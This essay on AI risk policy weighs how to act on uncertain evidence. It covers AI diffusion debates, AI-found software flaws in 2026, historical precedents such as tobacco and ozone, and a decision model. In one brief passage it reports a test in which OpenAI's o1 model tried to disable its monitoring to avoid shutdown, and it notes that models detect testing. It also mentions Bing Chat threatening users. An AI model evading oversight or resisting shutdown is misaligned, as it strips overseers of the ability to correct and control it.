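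Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples fits the argument less well. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors a flood of false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis, so in the tests it had partly relied on diagnoses made by doctors. Narayanan and Kapoor use this failure to explain why hospitals are slow to adopt complex models. But hospitals had already put this one into use, so their caution did not keep it away from patients, and a more capable tool would have done less harm.

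Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish access from use. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that almost a year after ChatGPT's first "thinking" model came out, fewer than 1% of its users used such models on any given day. GPT-5 then increased their use dramatically by choosing automatically when to switch to one. So a change in the product can sometimes remove an obstacle to adoption without people changing their habits.

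Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the argument in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They chart opinions on two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential, and how seriously they take the obstacles to its effects. Many heads of AI companies take only the potential seriously, while people who want AI to fit into existing professions and rules take only the obstacles seriously. Kapoor and colleagues take both seriously, and say that few others do.

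Kapoor and colleagues give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. They also ask whether drug testing could become faster. This possibility makes slow diffusion less reassuring as a protection against harm. If institutions can remove the obstacles to useful AI, the slow pace is partly a choice, and some of the rules that delay benefits also prevent accidents.

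### Fast adopters, single attackers and AI research

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replies to Narayanan and Kapoor in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that they looked at the most cautious institutions, while the most aggressive adopters will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital may need years of meetings to buy a sepsis tool, but its doctors can open ChatGPT on their own. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

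These percentages depend heavily on what counts as use. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Using AI to transcribe a doctor's notes puts patients at much less risk than using it to choose their treatment.

The AI Futures Project offers a better counterexample, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X. After an update that the group describes as untested, Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly took it down and then put it back, and people kept asking it factual questions. Caution in hospitals does not protect people from a company that is careless with a product that reaches millions at once.

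Average adoption hardly matters for deliberate harm. A technology used in 1% of working hours may already be in full use among the few people who want to break into a hospital's computers, because they don't need a procurement department's approval. A tool that works one time in ten would be useless to most businesses, but may be good enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer this with a separate argument about defence. They expect little from training models to refuse harmful requests, because a request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They would rather strengthen email filters and browsers, and control biological weapons where people buy and screen the materials. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers find them. This is a good answer where defenders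 can make repairs quickly and survive an occasional failure. It is less convincing for a biological weapon, because a single failure could kill many people.

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about AI research. It expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. It argues that most obstacles to adoption are weak inside AI companies, which face little regulation and know how to use their own systems. It adds that a superintelligent AI could then help overcome obstacles elsewhere, for instance by persuading officials to reduce bureaucracy.

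Narayanan and Kapoor reply that better technical design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, although they concede that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves self-improvement. By November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues were testing for self-improvement by giving AI agents open-ended research to do. Expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. The researchers see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Their test is evidence that agents could not yet complete research projects alone, but AI can speed up research by doing only parts of it. Faster research would also give companies, courts and security teams less time to adapt to each new model.

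### What happened to programmers' output

Programming is a good field for measuring how much AI's abilities affect the outside world, because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026).

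Coding activity rose by up to 1.5 doublings, or 180%, while releases rose by 0.4 doublings. The 180% is the largest effect found, so the typical gap between coding and releases may be smaller. Still, the result fits Charles Jones's image of connected pipes. Someone has to decide what to build, check that it works and find people who want it, and faster coding does little to speed up those steps.

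The study is better evidence that benefits spread slowly than that harm grows slowly. An attacker can skip many of the steps that delay a software company, since malicious code needs no willing customers and may only have to work once. Companies could also speed up the slow steps by giving more of them to AI, so the ratio between coding and releases may not last.

### Objections to the Covid comparison

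Pavón, who teaches AI law, makes the most direct objection to the comparison between AI and Covid. He writes in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that Covid spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI reaches people through markets, regulation, purchasing decisions and liability rules. He is right about ordinary business use, and Narayanan and Kapoor make largely the same point about adoption. But criminals can avoid most of these institutions. Covid's spread also depended to some extent on human behaviour, since people in Britain reduced their contacts before the law required it.

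Coogan adds that the risk is uneven. Almost anyone could fall ill during the pandemic, so it made sense to warn everybody. But patients still want a human surgeon, and parents will not accept a robot teacher for their children, so many people outside the software industry had little reason to change their lives in February 2026. This is a serious objection to Shumer's warning about jobs, but a weaker one to warnings about cyberattacks, which can hurt a bank's customers even if they have never used AI.

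His argument that Covid followed an S-curve is also relevant, but it does little to weaken the case for acting early, because by his own rough figure, about a billion people had reported infections by the time the curve flattened.

Researchers who replied to Krakovna's post in 2020 focused on how much time and control people would have. One pointed out that most institutions had acted within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March, which was too slow for Covid but should be fast enough if people had several years' warning about AI. But the same researcher doubted that AI would produce an obvious crisis of the kind that speeds up decisions. A few years may also be less time than it seems if AI capabilities keep doubling.

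The researcher also argued that developers can avoid deploying a dangerous AI system, whereas governments cannot stop new diseases from arising and must limit their effects. Krakovna answered that safer laboratories and less contact with wild animals can prevent some outbreaks. The difference still matters because the company that builds a model decides when to release it, and early action can begin with that decision.

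Another reply was that the direct effects of AI would be as obvious as those of cars are to anyone who goes outside, so the public would notice the problem in time. Krakovna agreed that people would see the effects but doubted that they would draw the right conclusion, because someone with a harmless household robot might take it as proof that more powerful systems would be harmless too.

Several of Pavón's other objections concern only Shumer's rhetoric. Pavón says that Shumer used AI to write the essay, that Shumer profits from urgency as the head of an AI company, and that practicing for an hour a day is weak advice for someone expecting an upheaval. These are reasons to trust Shumer less, but they do not affect Krakovna's argument about institutions.

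AI also differs from a virus in that it can strengthen defences against the attacks it makes possible. Cybersecurity events in 2026 are the best test so far of how much this helps.

### Warnings about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic warned in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people who would use them dangerously, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe.

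Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's team for testing such dangers, told Wired that people should prepare for the abilities to be widely available in 6, 12 or 24 months, according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*. In a technical post, his team wrote that it expected defenders to benefit more than attackers eventually, but that attackers might have the advantage at first if AI companies released models carelessly. Anthropic later estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that a major attack on the code of most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

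Anthropic therefore held the model back from the public and gave access to a group of large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software first. The Sociable's *Unauthorized access to Anthropic’s Mythos model raises AI security concerns* cites a Bloomberg report that a small group in a private forum got in through an outside vendor on the first day, but had not used the model for hacking.

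### Thousands of flaws and few recorded repairs

The partners found flaws much faster than many developers could repair them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reported in May that the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Some companies kept up, including Mozilla, which repaired 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. The volunteers and small teams who maintain much of the world's open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, had more trouble. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that they had repaired only 75 of the 530 serious flaws disclosed to them so far. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

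Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, quoted in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, said that a published repair gives attackers a blueprint for exploiting the flaw in unpatched systems.

In November the security company VulnCheck counted what had happened to Anthropic's findings. The figures below come from VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

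| Anthropic's findings by 2 November 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Total | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public register | 7,349 |
| Listed, but duplicates | 1,654 |
| Listed, but withdrawn | 419 |
| Remaining in the register | 5,276 |
| Remaining, not yet reported to maintainers | 193 |
| Remaining, reported but not marked as fixed | 4,866 |
| Remaining, marked as fixed | 217 |

Only about 4% of the remaining findings had a recorded repair. But the total exaggerates the danger, because most of the findings are candidates that nobody has checked. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received and concluded that 19 described no vulnerability. In May, however, outside firms and Anthropic had confirmed over 90% of a sample of serious findings, so the quality evidently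 varies.

The number of recorded repairs probably understates how much defensive work is done. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source findings. When a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco finds and quietly repairs a flaw in its own software, the repair does not appear in the register.

### The damage by December 2026

Few documented attacks used the flaws Anthropic's models had found. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public vulnerability catalogue to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attackers exploiting two of them. Criminals had also begun using AI to find flaws. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* mentions that Google had confirmed the first case of real attackers using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown flaw.

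In the most alarming episode, in October, security researchers using OpenAI and Google models, not Mythos, found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. The language's developers issued emergency repairs on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (October 2026). Six months after Anthropic's announcement, other companies' models were also finding flaws in some of the world's most important software, as Graham had warned they might.

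News of the PHP flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before websites installed the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass attacks, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026).

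In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...*, November 2026). The thieves had spent months preparing, held sham job interviews and hijacked one of Binance's AI tools. The security executive Ori Segal argued that the tool was the only new element of the attack (The Jerusalem Post, *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, November 2026). If he is right, the theft is weak evidence that AI makes attackers more capable, but good evidence that companies create new weaknesses when they adopt it.

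### Harm prevented and harm that never came

The PHP flaws are the best candidate for a case in which defenders prevented harm. The attacks on the decoys showed that the flaws worked and that someone was trying to exploit them, so a lack of attackers cannot explain why mass attacks did not follow. Repairs and temporary restrictions are a more likely explanation. Nobody has estimated how many sites they protected, and the restrictions also hindered people who wanted to use those sites.

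Mozilla's 271 repairs are harder to count as prevented attacks, because criminals never exploit most flaws. If they had exploited the Firefox flaws at the same rate as the ones VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, the repairs would have prevented about one attack. The number could be higher, since attackers have less use for a flaw that the software's maintainers already know about.

The people who gained access to Mythos on its first day did no known damage, although no defender stopped them. More importantly, thousands of flaws are still unrepaired, yet nobody had documented a wave of attacks on the affected programs by December. Some of the flaw reports may be wrong, and Anthropic helped defend the programs by keeping technical details secret while maintainers worked on the flaws. Attackers may also have been slower to acquire or use such models than Anthropic feared.

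The record could also understate the harm, because companies can take months to discover a break-in and may never announce it. Graham's longest time frame also runs until April 2028. The documented damage from AI-discovered flaws had grown much less than the number of flaws found, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that defence can keep harm from rising with capability. But defenders had needed unusual help. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and committed up to $100 million in free use so that defenders could start first, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had released the model to everyone in April.

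## What counts as evidence before any harm is observed

By December 2026, AI models had found thousands of flaws in widely used software, but few documented attacks had followed. People who accept both facts can still disagree about how much each one proves. Someone who favours early action can treat the flaws as evidence of danger, while an opponent can treat the small number of documented attacks as evidence of safety.

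### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects on society. A government that acts too early may entrench useless or even harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious damage. The report recommends no particular policy. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

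The dilemma is worse for dangers that depend on future capabilities, because the evidence for them comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. Bengio and colleagues find solid evidence of harm from AI-generated media, such as faked intimate images.

An observation is evidence of a danger if it is more likely when the danger is real than when it is not. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new kind of AI system will eventually cause serious harm. The table uses Bayes' rule and invented probabilities to show how three observations would change that estimate.

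| Observation | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm so far, and none expected yet | 95% | 100% | 9.5% |
| No harm several years after the expected date | 30% | 100% | 3.2% |
| A laboratory test finds a dangerous ability | 80% | 20% | 31% |

The absence of damage hardly changes the estimate before harm is expected, but it lowers the estimate considerably once the expected date has passed. People who warn of a danger should therefore say when they expect harm, because otherwise no amount of waiting could show that they were wrong. The last row depends on the test's false alarm rate. If harmless systems also failed the test 80% of the time, a failure would leave the estimate at 10%.

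### Mechanisms, tests and near misses

Knowing how something causes harm can be enough to justify action. Undark's *Are Evidence-Based Medicine and Public Health Incompatible?* (2024) retells how John Snow, a London physician, mapped cholera deaths in 1854. The deaths clustered around one water pump, and he correctly concluded that contaminated water spread the disease. But a plausible mechanism can also mislead. From the 1970s, doctors noticed less heart disease among women who took hormones after menopause, and prescribed hormones to millions. Later experiments suggested that the treatment raised some women's risk of heart attacks and breast cancer.

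*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do enormous damage. Physicists can calculate the explosion, but no comparable theory exists for AI, because new abilities sometimes appear unexpectedly and researchers understand little about how the models work inside.

Laboratory tests partly make up for the missing theory. Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. In another test, researchers made it appear to the company's o1 model that it was being monitored and would be shut down if it pursued its goal, and it tried to disable the monitoring 5% of the time. The test shows that such behaviour is possible, but the 5% figure cannot be applied to ordinary use because the researchers constructed the situation.

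Bengio and colleagues call the difference between test results and real-world performance the "evaluation gap". Tests can overstate a model's usefulness, because real tasks are messier, and its safety, because models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new AI models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They had no evidence that any novice had succeeded. Developers themselves sometimes accept a fairly low standard of evidence when the possible harm is very large and the precaution still lets them sell the product.

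Near misses can reveal a danger that goes unnoticed despite a good safety record. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, note that the space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes prove little, because even with a 28% chance of disaster on each flight, the shuttle would have had about a 5% chance of surviving all nine.

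The rubber seals in the booster rockets were better evidence, because they had come back damaged from several shuttle flights before Challenger's last. Engineers at the company that built the boosters argued against the launch the night before, but managers overruled them. Casper and colleagues use Challenger to warn against relying on a lack of accidents, but it also shows that a near miss can reveal how a later accident will happen.

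Outsiders can learn from a near miss only if they can examine it. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. The chatbot could not hurt them, and Microsoft fixed the problem. But Casper and colleagues write that the company never published a report explaining what had gone wrong, so other developers could not learn from the incident.

### The same dispute among epidemiologists

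Epidemiologists had a similar argument in 2020. In *Models v. Evidence*, Fuller (2020) described two traditions with "competing philosophies of scientific knowledge". Infectious disease epidemiologists work closely with public health officials and combine models with whatever data they can find. Clinical epidemiologists usually study treatments for patients and put more weight on the quality of the evidence.

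The second group has close ties to evidence-based medicine, a movement that ranks studies by how well they guard against error. It ranks explanations of why a treatment ought to work low, comparisons between people who chose the treatment and people who didn't higher, and randomised trials, which assign the treatment by chance, highest. In *When are models “just a model”?*, the epidemic modeller Hellewell (2020) notes that such trials are expensive and slow. According to *Epidemiological models and COVID-19*, models became governments' main guide early in the pandemic because there was little better evidence.

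Requiring strong evidence would have ruled out almost all non-medical measures against a pandemic. Boston Review later reported that, months before Covid-19, the World Health Organization had rated the evidence for nearly all such measures as "very low" in quality. It had also advised against contact tracing and quarantine for exposed people in any circumstances. The advice concerned influenza, which spreads too quickly for tracing to help much, so it did not necessarily apply to a coronavirus. Fuller cites a later review of Covid-19 studies that also rated the evidence as low or very low but still supported quarantine. These ratings reflect uncertainty about a measure's effect, and an uncertain measure may still be worth taking if its burden is small compared with the possible harm.

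Marc Lipsitch replied that the real division was between philosophies of action. He argued that scientists should consider every kind of evidence and decide by weighing the harm of being wrong in each direction. He cited an editorial on mobile phones and brain cancer in which two clinical epidemiologists recommended "cautious inaction" until research had firmly documented a risk. The two epidemiologists thought infectious agents called for far more precaution.

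This distinction is sensible because each infection can cause more infections, while a tumour is not contagious. Mobile phones also show that a technology can grow quickly without its harm growing quickly too. Billions of people came to use them, and later research found no clear link to brain cancer.

John Ioannidis was less opposed to the first lockdowns than his article in March had suggested. In May he testified to the US Senate that they had been justified initially, when officials were reporting that the virus killed 3.4% of patients (Ioannidis, 2020). In *The Totality of the Evidence*, his reply to Fuller, he called it reasonable to consider alternatives to general lockdown "given what we know now" (Ioannidis, 2020). He also wanted policymakers to count the harm their own measures did. By then he and Lipsitch disagreed less about whether to act on poor data in March than about what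 to do as the data improved.

Fuller hoped to combine the two traditions. The American Council on Science and Health quotes him recommending "acting with one hand while collecting more information with the other". In his final response, published in Boston Review in June, he added that turning scientific facts into policy inevitably involves values.

Fuller told Undark in 2024 that the two camps had become more entrenched. Gordon Guyatt, who coined the term "evidence-based medicine", accepted that officials had to decide on poor evidence but called it a terrible mistake not to admit how poor it was. Paul Glasziou, his colleague in the movement, said officials had done too little research afterwards to check whether their measures worked. Trisha Greenhalgh, who wrote a popular textbook on evidence-based medicine, answered that trials suit simple questions in stable conditions and have serious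 limitations in a fast-changing pandemic.

Greenhalgh's reply is convincing for March 2020, when a trial would have finished too late, but less so for the following two years. Officials could have introduced some measures in randomly chosen districts first and compared the results, at least where a short delay would not have been dangerous.

### The case for a high standard

People who ask for stronger evidence in AI policy start from different premises. In the 2024 article *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers limited their demand to measures that are costly or hard to undo. They wrote, in a sentence that Casper and colleagues quote, that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They also called for incident reports and for experts to test AI systems by attacking them.

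They proposed four milestones: a classification of risks, research on how much AI adds to each, a classification of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to circumstances. Casper and colleagues agree with all four but call them "unworkably vague". This is a fair criticism, because unless people know in advance what would meet each milestone, somebody who dislikes a policy can always say that the classification needs more work.

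Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, argued in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand AI's "marginal risks", the dangers it adds to those of existing computer systems. He treats current law as a good enough default, so those who want new rules have to show what has changed. For example, if a chatbot gives a would-be poisoner the same information as a search engine, and no faster, a rule for chatbots alone will prevent very little.

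Marginal risk is a good way to compare dangers, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend it in the California report. But the result depends on the baseline. If each new model adds 10% to the risk of the one before it, every release looks like a small change, yet after ten releases the risk is 2.6 times as high. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available before chatbots, avoids this problem. Casado's version also leaves open who will measure the risk. If only the developer can run the necessary tests, a government that has to wait for the results depends on the company it might regulate.

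In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor write that estimating the probability of catastrophe from AI as capable as humans is "not meaningful", because there are no past data against which to calibrate it. In an essay the same year, they consider three possible foundations for such an estimate: the record of similar events, a theory from which to calculate it, and the judgement of forecasters. The first two exist for asteroid impacts but not for AI catastrophe, and a forecaster's success in predicting elections or wars does not show that they can judge an event without precedent.

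Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of catastrophe. This is a strong objection to any policy justified at a 10% risk but not at 0.1%, since nobody can show which figure is closer. But the objection applies equally to low estimates, because someone who calls the risk negligible has no better data than someone who calls it high. It is therefore not evidence that doing nothing is safe. This uncertainty is one reason they prefer measures that build resilience.

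### Whether the available evidence is biased

Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is indispensable but argue that the existing evidence on AI is skewed, because developers choose what to disclose and researchers study what they can measure. Researchers find openly offensive statements by a language model more easily than subtle bias in its associations, for example. One study they cite found that many tests of whether AI systems are harmless mostly reflected the systems' general abilities.

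The evidence also depends on who does the research. In India, for example, inequality follows lines of caste, religion and language that Western researchers may not think to test. A study of 100 influential machine-learning papers found that they emphasised performance far more than users' rights or ethical principles. Technology companies employ or fund a large share of the people who study AI.

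Casper and colleagues' best argument is that companies may have a reason not to investigate dangers they suspect. Lawyers advise companies to be careful about recording dangers in writing, because an opponent may later use the documents in court. If so, a government that waits for evidence may wait indefinitely, and the lack of evidence is partly a result of its own inaction. Casper and colleagues conclude that poor evidence is a reason to require documentation and reporting now, although it can be a legitimate reason to postpone limits on what companies may build.

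Their suggestion that industry influence pushes the evidence in one direction is less convincing. Much of the evidence of growing danger in the California report comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and Google and Anthropic published similar warnings about their own models. Companies may even gain from such warnings, because they also advertise how powerful the products are. Funding is a reason to check a result independently, but it does not show whether the result is too reassuring or too alarming.

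Casper and colleagues also object that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* did not disclose the industry ties of five of the seventeen researchers who wrote it. Readers should have known about those ties. But the ties do not make the argument wrong, and two of the five later worked on the California report, which recommends that governments require more openness from AI companies.

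### Tobacco, fossil fuels and the early internet

Casper and colleagues compare three similar-sounding statements to show that calls for evidence can be a delaying tactic: one from a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from a 2024 letter by members of Congress opposing SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill. The resemblance shows that people have used such language to defend harmful products, but a person asking for proof today may still be right that the proof is missing.

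Bommasani and colleagues report that by the early 1950s several studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and that in 1954 the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52% higher among smokers. Tobacco companies had confirmed the danger in their own research but paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. The US government first required a warning on cigarette packets, a single line of text, in 1966.

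The early evidence about the risk of fossil fuels was a projection. In 1968, researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute told the institute that burning fossil fuels would warm the planet, and that a 25% rise in atmospheric carbon dioxide by 2000 was realistic. The actual rise over that period was about 14%, so they correctly predicted an increase but overestimated its speed. Between 63% and 83% of the projections ExxonMobil's scientists later made proved accurate, while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

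In both cases strong evidence existed, and companies hid or disputed it. Tobacco had also already caused harm. These histories are therefore a better argument for giving independent researchers access to what companies know than for acting on a danger that nobody, including the companies, has been able to demonstrate. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not assume AI companies have the same motives.

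Their third case, the internet, is closer to a warning before serious harm. Its designers built the first networks for a small community whose members trusted one another. Researchers were calling for better security by 1976, but in 1988 a student's program spread out of control and disabled or infected 5–10% of all connected machines within a day. The weaknesses persisted as the internet became a commercial network. A 2002 study described the many additional groups it had come to involve, including commercial providers, governments and owners of intellectual property. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the flaws were locked in by then, and conclude that safety is easier to build in early. This is plausible, though they do not estimate how much of a burden strict security rules would have placed on a young network, or whether it would have grown as it did.

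They also cite successful rules on pesticides, building standards and seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and the United States required belts in new cars from 1968. The seat belt rule shows that a safety requirement need not spoil a useful product. But it isn't a precedent for acting before harm appears, because people had already been dying in car crashes for decades.

### Ozone, where the prediction came first

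The ozone layer is a better precedent. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage it. CFCs are so stable that they drift up into the stratosphere intact. There ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

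The chlorine atom comes out of the reaction unchanged and can react again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The United States banned CFCs from most spray cans in 1978, before anyone had observed a loss of ozone caused by them, and a few other countries adopted similar bans.

The chemistry linking CFCs to ozone loss was right, but estimates of the damage kept changing, and they fell shortly before the worst damage was discovered. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences projected an eventual loss of about 7% of the world's ozone. Its estimate rose to about 16% in 1979 and fell to 2–4% in 1984. A year later, British scientists reported that ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by roughly a third each spring. The models had not predicted this because they left out reactions on the surface of ice clouds.

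Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who write that the prediction of ozone damage motivated people to look for it. That is true of much ozone research, but the British team found the ozone hole through routine measurements that had begun in the 1950s. Early monitoring can therefore reveal harm even when nobody knows exactly what to look for.

When the only evidence against CFCs was a chemical mechanism, a few countries gave up a use that was easy to replace. Governments accepted much larger costs after the ozone hole was observed, and in September 1987 they signed the Montreal Protocol, which cut CFC production worldwide. The strongest proof that chlorine had caused the hole came from research flights whose results appeared just after the signing. Governments thus did more as the evidence improved, which fits the principle in *A Path for Science- and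 Evidence-Based AI Policy* fairly well, provided that a chemical mechanism counts as evidence.

AI policy has no equivalent of the two equations in the ozone case. Researchers can measure whether a model knows how to grow a pathogen, but they cannot calculate how many people will use that knowledge. The ozone case supports modest early measures where the route from cause to damage is equally clear, which is nearly true of software flaws. It is a weaker argument for acting early against dangers whose mechanism is still disputed.

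### When prevention leaves nothing to see

The harm that a measure prevents is the harm that would have occurred without it, minus the harm that did occur, and only the harm that did occur can be observed. If a government acts and no harm follows, it may have prevented a disaster or responded to a false alarm, and the public sees the same result either way. People who count only observed harm as evidence will therefore judge a measure that prevented all harm to have been a mistake.

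One way to tell whether a measure prevented a harm or the harm would not have happened anyway is to look at people the measure did not protect. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that had infected soldiers at a base in New Jersey. The expected epidemic never came, but the vaccine cannot explain why, because about four-fifths of Americans were not vaccinated and the virus did not spread among them either. An essay published by the American Enterprise Institute contrasts that year with early 2020, when the threat was "both real and urgent". The contrast is supported by the large number of people Covid-19 killed despite the measures against it.

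Scientists can't compare protected and unprotected groups when everyone shares the same protection, as with the ozone layer. They can instead check whether the cause and the damage decline together. Chlorine in the stratosphere has fallen since the late 1990s, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. They can also model what would have happened without the protection. Paul Newman and colleagues estimated in 2009 that unrestricted CFC production would have destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. The estimate depends on assumptions about how fast production would have grown, but scientists have tested the chemistry behind it against the ozone hole that did appear.

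No novice is known to have carried out a biological attack since AI companies introduced biological safeguards in 2025. This could mean that the safeguards worked or that the warning was a false alarm. To help tell which, researchers could give some volunteers a model without safeguards and others only a search engine, then compare how well they carry out harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. Companies could also report how many serious attempts their safeguards blocked. Openly published models provide another test, because users can remove the safeguards more easily. If these models reached the same ability and years passed without an attack, the original warning would look more like a false alarm. The result would still be uncertain, since very few people try to make biological weapons.

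Forecasters can make all of these checks easier by recording in advance what they expect to happen with and without a measure, and by what date. The CDC did this in its Ebola forecast, so researchers could later ask how much of the gap between projected and actual cases the response explained. If a warning describes a disaster but gives no date, researchers have nothing to compare with what happened.

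## Weighing a false alarm against acting too late

A government that cannot tell whether a warning is right can still compare two possible mistakes. It can raise a false alarm by taking costly action against a harm that would not have happened, or it can wait and lose something that earlier action would have saved.

### A small decision model

Suppose a threat is real with probability p and would cause a loss H. Acting early costs C and prevents the whole loss. If the government waits for a clear signal, it pays C only if the threat is real, but by then it can prevent only a share s of H.

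| Choice | Loss if the threat is real | Loss if it is not | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | C | C | C |
| Wait, then act | C + (1 − s)H | 0 | p(C + (1 − s)H) |

Early action has the lower average loss when

C(1 − p) < p(1 − s)H

With C = 1, H = 100 and p = 5%, the expected cost of a false alarm is 0.95 and the expected cost of acting too late is 5(1 − s). Waiting is then better only if s, the share of the loss that late action still prevents, is more than 81%.

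With the same C and H, the probability needed to justify early action depends heavily on s.

| Share of the loss that late action prevents | Early action is better if p is above |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 81% | 5% |
| 95% | 17% |
| 99% | 50% |

Suppose one person puts the probability of harm at 3% and another puts it at 30%. Both should act early if late action would prevent only half of the loss, and both should wait if it would prevent 99%. Their disagreement affects the decision only in between. At 95%, for example, the first should wait and the second should act early.

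Most of the arguments about AI are claims about one of these four quantities.

| Argument | Claim in the model |
|---|---|
| The trend will continue and lead to harm | p is high |
| Curves bend, and capability is not harm | p is low |
| The danger grows while governments draft laws | s is low |
| People can adapt as a technology spreads | s is high |
| Restrictions hold back useful products and take up officials' time | C is high |
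| The damage could be ruinous | H is very large |

In Britain in mid-March 2020, the probability p that the threat was real was close to 1, because the coronavirus was already spreading and killing people. The expected loss from a false alarm, C(1 − p), was therefore close to zero, and even a small loss from delay was a reason to hurry. For most of the projected harms of AI, people disagree about p, so the expected loss from a false alarm matters much more.

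The model favors early action by assuming that it prevents the whole loss, which rarely happens in practice. If early action prevents only a share e, the right side becomes p(e − s)H. In the example, early action would then have to prevent at least 19 percentage points more of the loss than late action.

### Waiting when a choice is hard to reverse

In the model, the signal is free information. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that such information makes waiting valuable when a decision is irreversible.

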